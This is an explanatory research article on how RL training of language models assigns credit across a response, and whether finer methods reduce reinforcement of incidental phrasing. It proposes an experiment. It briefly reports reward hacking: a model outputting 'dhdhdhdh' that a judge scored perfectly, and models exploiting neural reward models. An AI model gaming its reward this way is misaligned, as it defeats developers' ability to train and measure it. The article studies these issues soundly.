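# Measuring whether finer credit assignment reduces reinforcement of incidental content

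## How outcome-only training assigns credit to a whole response

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions brought about a result that arrives only at the end. It has become a practical problem for large language models because developers now train them to reason by having them write out long solutions and rewarding the ones that reach the right answer. The reward is a single number for a long string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, gives solution lengths ranging from about 500 tokens for grade-school problems to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics.

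If the answer is right, a widely used training algorithm reinforces every token in the response equally, including a pet phrase at the start, a check that changed nothing and a wrong turn that the model later abandoned. Researchers have proposed many ways to divide the credit more finely, and Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, includes 56 of them. Even if these methods make a model more accurate, they may not keep it from picking up habits that did nothing to earn the reward.

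### From a sampled response to an update

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. The model writes a response by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities, and a complete response generated during training is called a rollout.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, the score for a rollout comes from a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training that replaces that network with a checking function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used this kind of reward for its reasoning model. The model had to give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a rule checked whether the answer was correct. A second reward, weighted equally,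 was for following the format. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs. The simplest verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Next comes the policy-gradient update. For every token in the rollout there is a direction in which to nudge the model's parameters so that this token becomes more likely in its context. The update multiplies each direction by a number and adds up the results:

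$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome is than expected. Training makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of $A_t$ scales the update. The question in credit assignment is whether $A_t$ may differ from one token to the next.

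Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an earlier algorithm, lets it differ. PPO trains a value network alongside the policy to predict, at each token, how well the response will turn out. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

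$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}, \qquad A_{i,t} = A_i \ \text{ for every token } t$$

The right-hand equation is broadcast credit. GRPO also limits how far an update can move a token's probability, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, and, in its original version, divides each rollout's total by its length. None of these adjustments depends on what a token contributed to the answer.

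DeepSeekMath's own runs used rewards from a trained reward model, but the formula is simpler with a right-or-wrong reward. If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so a success gets more credit the rarer it is. When the whole group succeeds or the whole group fails, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*).

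### One response, line by line

An invented case makes this concrete. The prompt asks how many positive divisors 72 has. The model samples eight rollouts and two of them reach the right answer, 12. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. One of the two correct rollouts runs like this:

| Line | Text | Part it plays | Broadcast credit per token |
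|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Alright, let's untangle this one." | Verbal tic | +1.73 |
| 2 | "Each number from 1 to 8 pairs with a larger one, so there are 16." | Wrong line, later bypassed | +1.73 |
| 3 | "Factor instead: 72 = 2³ × 3²." | Causal step | +1.73 |
| 4 | "So there are (3 + 1)(2 + 1) = 12 divisors." | Follows from line 3 | +1.73 |
| 5 | "Check: 8 × 9 = 72, good." | Redundant check | +1.73 |
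| 6 | "Answer: 12." | Final answer | +1.73 |

Line 2 is wrong because 5 and 7 do not divide 72, but it gets the same credit as line 3, which recovered from the error. This rollout therefore equally reinforces factoring, using the word "untangle", miscounting in pairs, and multiplying the factors back together at the end.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a model may try several wrong approaches before it finds the answer, and that training then reinforces all of them. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation, that GRPO reinforces useful derivations, repeated checks and abandoned branches together. Outcome-only training also penalizes all the correct lines of a solution whose only mistake is in the last line.

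### What makes content incidental

Incidental content is text in a rewarded rollout that could be replaced without changing the chance of success. Reinforcing it is also called hitchhiking. We can test whether a passage is incidental by keeping everything before it, replacing the passage with something else, letting the model finish many times, and checking whether the success rate changes.

The result depends heavily on which replacements are used. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applies a test of this kind to single sentences of a model's reasoning and counts only replacements that differ in meaning from the original, because at some points the context almost determines what the model writes next. At line 4, for example, the factorization is already written, so nearly every new sample will multiply 4 by 3 again. If those samples counted as replacements, the test would show no change in success,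 and a necessary line would appear dispensable.

A passage can also be replaceable where it stands even though the response needs its content somewhere. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often regenerate an idea after someone has removed it. Without line 3, a model more practised at such problems than the one in the example might still factor 72 a sentence later, and its success rate would barely drop even though the factorization solves the problem. The paper therefore uses a stricter measure, which requires the content to be absent from the entire rest of the response. Zhang makes the general point that credit is a contrast between what the model wrote and a stated alternative, under a stated way of continuing, and that different alternatives define different quantities.

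By this test, lines 1 and 5 are incidental and line 3 is not. Replacing line 2 would have raised the chance of success, so it is harmful rather than incidental, but broadcast credit still strengthens it.

Whether content is incidental also depends on the verifier. Singh and colleagues used a strict verifier that accepted only boxed answers, and a lenient one that took the last number in the response when it found no box. The strict verifier gives no reward without a box, so the box is causal. With the lenient verifier, a model can often leave out the box without losing reward, and models trained with it gradually stopped boxing their answers.

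Some unwanted content does raise the reward, so it is not incidental. Karpathy described a training run in which a language model judged mathematical solutions. The rewards suddenly jumped to near perfect, but the solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge happened to give full marks. Replacing that string would lower the reward. A milder case would be a tedious check that catches a real error one time in fifty. Both cases call for a better reward rather than finer credit assignment, since a perfectly precise method would find the string or the check and reinforce it more efficiently.

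### Two ways of dividing the credit

*CreditFilter* (2026) sorts existing methods by what they do to the shared advantage. Some, such as Monte Carlo credit, give each token or step its own advantage, which requires extra sampling, extra passes through a model or an additional trained network. Others, known as token weighting, keep the rollout's advantage and rescale it for each token.

Monte Carlo credit rests on a convenient property of text: one can return to any point in a response by feeding the partial text back to the model. From a given point $s$, the method samples $K$ continuations and records the fraction that succeed, $\hat V(s)$. The credit of a step is the change in that fraction across it:

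$$\hat A_{\text{step}} = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}})$$

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaces PPO's value network with this estimator and gives all the tokens in a step the same value. Singh and colleagues instead cut each response at five fixed positions and assign credit to each of the six resulting segments.

Token weighting needs no continuations. It multiplies the broadcast advantage by a weight, $A_{i,t} = w_{i,t}A_i$, based on a signal that takes little compute to obtain. A common choice is entropy, which measures how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens. Others include the token's probability and the size of certain gradients. *ARCA* (2026) uses non-negative weights that sum to 1 over a response, so uniform credit is the special case in which each of $T$ tokens has weight $1/T$. Other methods keep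 the average weight at 1. In both cases the total weight is fixed, so reducing one token's weight increases the combined weight of the others.

The next table applies both methods to the divisor example. The success rates and weights are again invented. The weights imitate an entropy signal and average 1 across lines of equal length. The two credit columns are on different scales, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful.

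| Line | Success rate, before → after | Monte Carlo credit | Token weight | Weighted credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, tic | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 | +2.60 |
| 2, wrong line | 0.25 → 0.10 | −0.15 | 1.2 | +2.08 |
| 3, causal step | 0.10 → 0.95 | +0.85 | 1.6 | +2.77 |
| 4, multiplication | 0.95 → 1.00 | +0.05 | 0.5 | +0.87 |
| 5, redundant check | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.56 |
| 6, answer | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.52 |

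With exact success rates, Monte Carlo credit works as hoped. The tic and the check get no credit, the wrong line gets a penalty even though the rollout succeeds, and the credits add up to 0.75, the difference between the initial success rate and the reward of 1. But line 4 gets almost no credit because the model would nearly always have written it anyway, so low Monte Carlo credit does not prove that a line was incidental. The same caution applies to Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that most steps in a model's solutions barely change the chance of success, since some of those steps are padding and others are ones the model was almost certain to write.

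In practice, the method estimates success rates from sampled continuations, and the estimates are poor when there are few samples. If the true rate is 0.25 both before and after the tic, and the method samples four continuations at each point, the two estimates will differ about two-thirds of the time. When they differ, the tic gets at least 0.25 of credit or blame by chance.

The effect of finer credit also depends on whether the method keeps the broadcast term. VinePPO replaces it. The general form that Singh and colleagues give for dense rewards (rewards for intermediate steps) adds the step's credit to the rollout's advantage, so the tic still receives the full +1.73 even when its own credit is zero.

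The effect of token weighting depends on the signal that sets the weights. In the invented numbers, the tic gets more credit than under plain GRPO because a solution can open in many ways, which makes entropy high there. A different signal might give the tic less credit. Zhou and colleagues derive their weights from a map of which steps later reasoning uses, and a tic should score low on such a map. But positive weights can't change the sign of an update. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses positive weights with an average of 1, and in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) the verifier's verdict on the whole response still sets the direction of the update. Such schemes can reinforce line 2 less, but they can't push it down. Zhang warns against treating these weighting signals as measures of causal contribution unless someone has calibrated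 them against actual continuations or interventions.

### Why a better score does not settle the matter

The divisor example follows one successful rollout. Training also makes the text of the six failed rollouts less likely, so if those also opened with "untangle", the phrase is reinforced by the success and discouraged by the failures. An experiment therefore needs to test whether broadcast credit strengthens incidental content over many rollouts, and whether finer credit reduces any strengthening.

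Most comparisons of these methods, including the VinePPO study, report accuracy. Accuracy is nearly useless for measuring incidental content, because such content by definition doesn't change the chance of a right answer. For example, two models can get the same benchmark score even if one opens every solution with the same phrase and the other never does.

A rise in accuracy also doesn't show that a method has stopped rewarding filler. The rise may come from less noisy updates, stronger pushes on the steps that matter, or simply the step size. Singh and colleagues obtained a gain by choosing training prompts more carefully, then found that plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of it. Their results for Monte Carlo credit are even harder to interpret as evidence about habits. On one small model, Monte Carlo credit finished 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO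 after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of generated tokens. Both figures measure only accuracy, and a method could have reached either one with more verbal tics or fewer.

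## What theory predicts for content that does not affect the answer

In the divisor example, successes reinforced the verbal tic and failures discouraged it. In the simplest case, if a piece of text has no effect on the chance of success, these updates cancel on average, even under broadcast credit. The probability of incidental content then changes only through sampling noise. Real training differs from this case in several ways, some of which consistently reinforce or discourage incidental content.

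### Why the average push is zero

Let $s$ be the prompt and the response text up to some point. The model picks the next token $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, finishes the response and gets a reward $R$ of 1 or 0. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability that $R = 1$ after the model picks $a$. Let $V(s)$ be that probability before the pick, which is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

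GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which we can treat here as a fixed baseline $b$. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation for now, this one choice contributes on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] \;=\; \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; \sum_a \big(Q(s,a)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

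The last step holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. Now suppose the choice makes no difference, so that $Q(s,a) = V(s)$ for every token. The bracket is then a constant and moves outside the sum:

$$\big(V(s)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; \big(V(s)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so pushing all the options equally changes none of their probabilities. The same argument applies to each token in a phrase of several tokens.

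A neutral phrase can collect large positive credit. In the divisor example, the redundant check comes after the model has solved the problem, so almost every rollout that reaches that point succeeds, and the check gets +1.73 almost every time it appears. But going straight to the answer would also have gotten +1.73, and the two options compete for the same probability, so the credit favors neither. Adding up the credit on a phrase without considering what else the model might have written there will therefore make a neutral phrase look reinforced.

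The options at a point are rarely all equal, so it helps to have the general result. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Taking the gradient with respect to the score of token $a$ gives

$$\text{average push on the score of } a \;=\; \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]$$

The baseline cancels, and the bracket is the change in the chance of success across the token, which is the quantity Monte Carlo credit estimates. For Monte Carlo credit, Zhang proves that if an experimenter restores the same state before a piece of text and runs the alternatives under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of that text's credit. Broadcast credit and Monte Carlo credit therefore agree on average, so in this simple setting finer credit can improve on broadcast credit only by reducing noise.

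### Eight rollouts and a neutral marker

The noise is considerable. Suppose an experimenter makes about half of a model's responses open with a neutral marker, a phrase checked to have no effect on success. The model samples eight rollouts for one prompt. Four are correct, so the mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for correct rollouts and −1 for incorrect ones. Four of the eight rollouts open with the marker.

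If three of the four marked rollouts happen to be correct, the marker gets three pushes of +1 and one of −1, for a net push of +2. There are 70 ways to place four markers among eight rollouts, all equally likely because the marker has no effect on success.

| Marked rollouts that are correct | Arrangements | Net push on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 16 | −2 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +2 |
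| 4 | 1 | +4 |

The update makes the marker more likely in 17 of the 70 arrangements and less likely in another 17. For nearly half of such prompts, the update therefore changes how often the model uses a phrase that does not affect the answer.

Over many prompts these pushes form a random walk. Their standard deviation is about 1.5 per prompt, so if the marker stayed in half the rollouts throughout, the total after 1,000 prompts would typically be around 48 in either direction. A phrase that helped slightly, so that on average 2.25 of the four rollouts containing it were correct, would accumulate about +500 over the same 1,000 prompts. Drift is small compared with even a slight real effect, but a neutral phrase has no real effect, so its total comes entirely from drift.

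Thousands of a model's phrases could drift in frequency during training, and some will become much more common. Readers of the trained model's output will notice those but not the ones that faded, so one model with a new verbal tic is poor evidence that training systematically favours tics. Repeating the run with other random seeds is more informative, because a systematic push would make the same phrase more common each time and drift would not.

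Noise can also change the policy's entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified update with random rewards and found that noise alone changes entropy by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. With two options, noise makes the choice more lopsided on average if the probability of one option is between 0.176 and 0.824, and more even if it is outside that range. The noise does not favour either option in advance. If all eight rollouts contain the marker, the four positive and four negative updates to its probability cancel exactly, so that probability does not change until a rollout without the marker is sampled.

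### How much noise finer credit removes

What follows is illustrative arithmetic, not a measurement. It uses the raw reward scale, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Take a neutral step at a point where the success rate $p$ is 0.5, the same as the baseline. Broadcast credit for the step is $R - 0.5$, which is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, so its standard deviation is 0.5. For Monte Carlo credit, the variances of the two success-rate estimates add up, so with $K$ independent continuations at each end of the step:

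$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{broadcast}} = p(1-p), \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{MC}} = \frac{2\,p(1-p)}{K}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{broadcast}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{MC}}} = \frac{K}{2}$$

With $K = 9$ the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the variance falls by a factor of 4.5. Credit precision, the inverse of the variance, rises from 4 to 18. With $K = 2$ the variance does not fall, and with a single continuation at each end Monte Carlo credit has twice the variance of the broadcast credit it replaces.

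This slows the marker's random walk but does not stop it. The typical distance drifted after a given number of prompts falls by a factor of about 2.1 (the square root of 4.5), so the marker would need 4.5 times as many prompts to drift as far. The method requires up to 18 extra continuations per step, or about half that if neighbouring steps share the estimate at their boundary.

The gain is larger for text that comes after the outcome is settled. In general, the mean square of broadcast credit at a point is

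$$V(s)\big(1-V(s)\big) + \big(V(s)-b\big)^2$$

The second term arises because the rollout is compared with the average for the whole prompt instead of the average from that point on. At the redundant check, $V(s)$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.56. Every check the model writes gets +0.75, and so does every direct answer. With only two correct rollouts in the group, both may contain the check by chance, and the update then strengthens it. Monte Carlo credit is exactly zero here, however few continuations are sampled. In theory, finer credit therefore has its clearest advantage on redundant checks and closing remarks.

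These figures assume that continuations restart from the same state. Zhang notes that feeding the text back to a model does not restore its exact internal state from the original run, and recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure the noise this adds.

Token weighting gives no comparable guarantee, because a weight of $w$ multiplies the variance by $w^2$. The invented entropy weight of 1.5 on the tic would multiply its variance by 2.25, and a weight of 0.5 would multiply it by 0.25.

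### Where a steady push can come from

The derivation shows that a neutral choice adds nothing, on average, to the update of any parameter in the network. However, other choices in the same rollout do change those parameters. If the update that makes "Factor instead" more likely also makes "untangle" more likely, the tic will grow steadily, because training consistently reinforces factoring. This effect of an update to one token on the probability of another is called coupling. Monte Carlo credit does not remove it, because the useful step still gets the same average update.

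GRPO usually samples a large batch of rollouts and then makes several updates from it, so by the later updates the model differs from the one that generated the text. Clipping uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It stops the algorithm from pushing the probability up once the ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.2, or pushing it down once the ratio falls below 0.8.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) analyses the effect of clipping when rewards carry no information. While a token's probability is within the clipping limits, the average gradient is still zero. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability and keeps those that would lower it. Below the lower limit it does the reverse, so on average the probability moves back towards the permitted range. These limits are proportional to the token's old probability. If the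 upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, while a token at 0.02 has a limit of 0.024. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, which could favour whatever the model already tends to write.

Clipping has no effect on a token with exactly zero credit, so exact step credit would remove this bias for neutral text, and a less noisy estimate would shrink it. Making only one update per batch also prevents the bias, because the ratio is then always 1.

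**Division by length.** The original GRPO divides each rollout's total by its length. Suppose an attempt will fail whatever the model writes next, and the baseline is 0.5. The model can stop at 100 tokens or pad the response to 200. Each token gets a penalty of 0.005 in the short response and 0.0025 in the long one, so training shifts probability towards padding. Where success is certain, the signs reverse and training favours shorter responses. The proof above does not apply because the credit now has a multiplier that depends on what the model writes.

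Some forms of token weighting have the same flaw. For example, two options may be equally likely and equally good but have weights of 1.5 and 0.5. If the success rate at that point is 0.9 and the baseline is 0.5, the option with the larger weight gets an average push of +0.10, whereas broadcast credit would give it zero. If the success rate is 0.1, the push is −0.10. Weights based on the token's own probability can have this effect. Weights based on entropy are the same for every option at a given point, so the pushes still cancel, at least until the method rescales the weights over the whole response.

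Dividing by the standard deviation does not favor any option in a choice that is neutral on every prompt, because it scales all the options equally. But it can favor or penalize a habit that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Suppose a habit raises success by 2 points on prompts the model solves 90% of the time and lowers it by 2 points on an equal number of prompts the model solves half the time. Overall accuracy does not change, but the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so the scaled effects are +0.067 and −0.04, and training strengthens the habit. Monte Carlo credit would measure both effects correctly but still produce the same imbalance if the algorithm kept the division.

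When the reward depends on the phrase itself, $Q(s,a)$ really is higher than $V(s)$, as with the "dhdhdhdh" string, so the remedy is a better reward. Shao and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended only on whether the response contained the string "python". After 20 training steps, more than 99% of the model's answers included reasoning in code.

The next table shows which of these problems finer credit can remove, assuming that step credit is exact and replaces the broadcast term. A method that instead adds step credit to the broadcast advantage keeps all of the broadcast term's problems.

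| Source of strengthening | Exact step credit | Token weighting | Remedy without finer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Removes it | Reduces it only for tokens with low weight | More rollouts per update |
| Coupling | Leaves it | Changes its size | No simple one |
| Clipping with old samples | Removes it for neutral text | Scales it by the weight | One update per batch |
| Division by length | Removes it for neutral text | Can add a similar bias | Divide by a constant |
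| Division by standard deviation | Leaves it | Leaves it | Drop the division |
| Reward for the phrase | Leaves it, may speed it up | Leaves it | Change the reward |

### Training on coin tosses

Assigning each reward by coin toss directly tests whether the estimator itself pushes the model in some direction. No token then affects the chance of reward, so the derivation predicts no systematic change in anything the model writes.

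Shao and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with a reward of 1 given at random half the time. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they trained with correct rewards. Before training, the model reasoned in Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. After training on random rewards, the share reached 95.6%.

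Reasoning in code did not affect the coin-flip reward, but it was associated with higher accuracy. Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and far less often when it did not, which would explain why accuracy rose as the model used code more. Most Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse under the same training.

Something therefore strengthened a habit that did not increase the reward. Frequent sampling is not enough to explain this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that random rewards reinforce probable responses because the model samples them more often, so they are rewarded more often by chance. But chance also penalizes them more often, as Shao and colleagues point out for correct answers: if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalized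 ones.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, tentatively in 2025 and more firmly in the February 2026 revision of their paper. They split each batch of 1,024 rollouts over eight updates, so the ratios could move away from 1. With clipping on, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose and the model used code more often. When they adjusted the batch sizes so that clipping could never occur, accuracy and code use did not rise as they did with clipping, but those runs also made one-eighth as many updates. When they instead removed clipping from the training code, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

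Chen and colleagues dispute the explanation. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the unclipped part averages zero and the correction may not. Summed over rollouts, the noise from the unclipped part grows with the square root of their number, while a bias from the correction grows in proportion to it. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would equal it after about 300 independent rollouts, less than a third of one of Shao and colleagues' batches. The training runs are still evidence against clipping as the full explanation.

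Chen and colleagues argue that strong models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. They define the damage as the credit that correct rollouts should have received but did not. For $n_c$ correct rollouts out of $G$, their formula gives an average damage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which equals all the credit that correct rollouts would have received under true rewards. Correct rollouts therefore get no net credit on average, however strong the model is. The account can explain why strong models are less unstable under random rewards, but it does not explain why random rewards would improve them.

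Memorization may explain much of the 21.4-point accuracy gain. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen after training on spurious rewards. On MATH-500, which Qwen had probably seen before, the model became more certain of the answers but worse at predicting the full text. They traced the recall of memorized answers to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons. On LiveMathBench, which did not have this leakage, accuracy rose only slightly. The 21.4 points are therefore a poor measure of better reasoning, but these results do not explain why uninformative rewards would push a model towards recall.

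Memorization cannot be the only cause, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, on identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards. On rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On rollouts from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Luck in which samples were rewarded cannot explain the difference between the models, because both received the same samples and the same rewards.

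In another of their experiments, the prompts asked the model to solve a maths problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never rose above 23%. Neither kind of prompt contained a problem to solve, so the gain must have come from updates in one context changing the model's behaviour in another, which is the kind of effect coupling would produce.

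The results also look much like drift. At the checkpoint with the largest average gain, 26.8 points, most of the gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A steady bias would give more consistent results, but a random walk could produce these if coupling occasionally turned it into a large change in behaviour.

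The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues report that random rewards can improve a model when the prompts are narrow, such as 100 maths problems, and the model already tends to answer them correctly. With broad prompts, random rewards made the model's output more random and weakened its abilities. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, leaves the cause of the gains open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

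The random-reward experiments show that incidental content can become more or less common in a real training run even when its average credit is zero. They do not show how large the effect is when rewards are informative. With correct rewards, Shao and colleagues saw code reasoning jump at first and then gradually decline as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. None of the random-reward runs compared broadcast credit with finer credit, so they did not test the prediction that finer credit would slow such drift.

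### Zero credit does not remove a habit

Suppose a model already opens 95% of its solutions with the same useless phrase. Exact credit assigns zero to that phrase and to every other opening, so the phrase stays at 95%, apart from any coupling with useful steps. Broadcast credit might instead weaken the habit by chance or strengthen it further.

Training can make a useless phrase less likely if the phrase takes the place of something better. Suppose that at one point the model can write a neutral phrase, a helpful step or a harmful step, and that the phrase's success rate initially equals the average of the three. The phrase gets no credit at first. As training makes the helpful step more common, the average rises above the phrase's success rate, and the phrase's credit becomes negative. A tic at the start of a response usually doesn't replace a helpful step, because the model can write the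 tic and then take the step anyway.

Training removes a habit of that kind only if something discourages it. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model can reduce a habit that appeared during training, but it helps preserve one that the reference model already had. Shao and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their runs. A limit on response length slightly lowers the expected reward for padding, because padding sometimes pushes the answer past the limit, and exact credit would reflect that reduction.

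Developers can also change the reward. Shao and colleagues tried rewards that a response could earn only if it did not contain the string "python". Before training, one OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, and it was right 21.0% of the time when it used code and 40.0% of the time when it did not. Rewarding this model for correct formatting or for matching a wrong answer made it worse. When those rewards also required the response not to contain "python", the model gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

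If the theory is correct, a habit that does not affect the answer and starts at a frequency of 40% should stay near 40% under finer credit and drift further under broadcast credit. Its frequency should therefore vary less across repeated runs under finer credit. A consistent fall well below 40% would need another explanation, such as the habit lowering reward in some unnoticed way or being linked to something that training discourages.

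## How a direct measurement would work

To test whether finer credit assignment makes a neutral habit drift less, an experimenter needs a habit that starts at a known frequency and has been confirmed to have no effect. Such habits are rare in natural text, but an experimenter can create one by training the model to use a particular phrase before reinforcement learning begins.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that broadcast GRPO gives every token in a rollout equal credit. The theorem covers only one rollout, so finding out whether filler becomes more common over a whole training run still requires a direct measurement.

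### Planting a neutral marker

The experimenter picks two openings that mean the same thing, such as "Let me work through this" and "Let me step through this", and collects solutions written by the base model. The experimenter then adds one of the openings to each solution, chosen by coin toss, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The choice must not depend on the prompt or on whether the solution is correct, because otherwise the opening will be correlated with success.

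Fine-tuning can set the frequency of a phrase in this way. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the Tülu 3 model uses on two-part maths problems, to one subset of its fine-tuning data. Changing the number of examples with and without the phrase changed how often the trained model used it, and a model fine-tuned without the phrase never produced it. However, the frequency in the model's responses does not exactly match the frequency in the data. Clay and colleagues put a film quotation into 20% of their fine-tuning examples, and four models produced it between 8% and 43% of the time. An experimenter would have to adjust the mixture until each opening appears in about half the responses.

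An even split is best because the marker can then drift in either direction and gets many updates. If one opening appeared in only 5% of responses, about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts would not contain it and so would not directly reinforce or discourage it.

The two openings differ in one word. If the model's vocabulary has a single token for each of those words, the experimenter can read the model's preference from its probabilities at that point, without sampling any responses:

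$$\text{log-odds} = \ln \frac{\pi(\text{work} \mid \text{prompt, "Let me"})}{\pi(\text{step} \mid \text{prompt, "Let me"})}$$

The measurement is the average of this number over a few hundred prompts that are never used in training. Zero means an even split, +1 means that "work" has about 73% of the two words' combined probability, and −1 means about 27%. Log-odds work better here than percentages because they equal the difference between the two words' scores, and updates add to or subtract from that difference.

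A second pair of phrases, such as "That completes the working" and "That finishes the working", should come after the solution, where finer credit in theory has its clearest advantage.

### Checking that the marker is neutral

To check neutrality, the experimenter forces each opening in turn and compares the success rates. With 20,000 completions per opening and a 50% success rate, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about one percentage point.

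Even a small real effect on success can add up to as much as the typical random drift. In groups of eight with half the rollouts correct and half marked, a success-rate difference of 1.2 percentage points between the openings would produce a total push of about 48 over 1,000 prompts, which is the size of that drift. But the push would be roughly the same in every run, so it would move the average of the runs and barely change their spread. An experiment that measures spread can therefore tolerate a marker that slightly affects success.

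The average effect can be near zero even when the effects on easy and hard prompts are opposite. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can weight those effects unequally, so that they no longer cancel and training keeps pushing in one direction. The experimenter should therefore compare success rates among prompts of similar difficulty. Training may also change how the model responds to the openings, so the experimenter should repeat the swaps on the final checkpoints.

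### Six training arms

Every arm starts from the same planted model and uses the same prompts.

| Arm | What it changes | What it helps to establish or rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast GRPO | Nothing | Gives the baseline amount of drift |
| Monte Carlo credit | Replaces the broadcast advantage with step credit | Tests whether measured credit reduces drift |
| Token weighting | Multiplies the advantage by weights based on entropy | Tests whether a cheap signal does the same |
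| Random-weight control | Uses random token weights | Rules out that any uneven weighting has the same effect |
| Random-reward control | Assigns rewards by coin toss | Shows how much drift noise and clipping produce alone |
| Broadcast GRPO, larger groups | Spends the Monte Carlo arm's compute on more rollouts | Rules out that extra sampling explains the benefit |

In the Monte Carlo arm, the marker should be a step of its own. Otherwise it receives the same credit as everything else in its step, and the experiment tests where the step boundaries fall as much as it tests the method.

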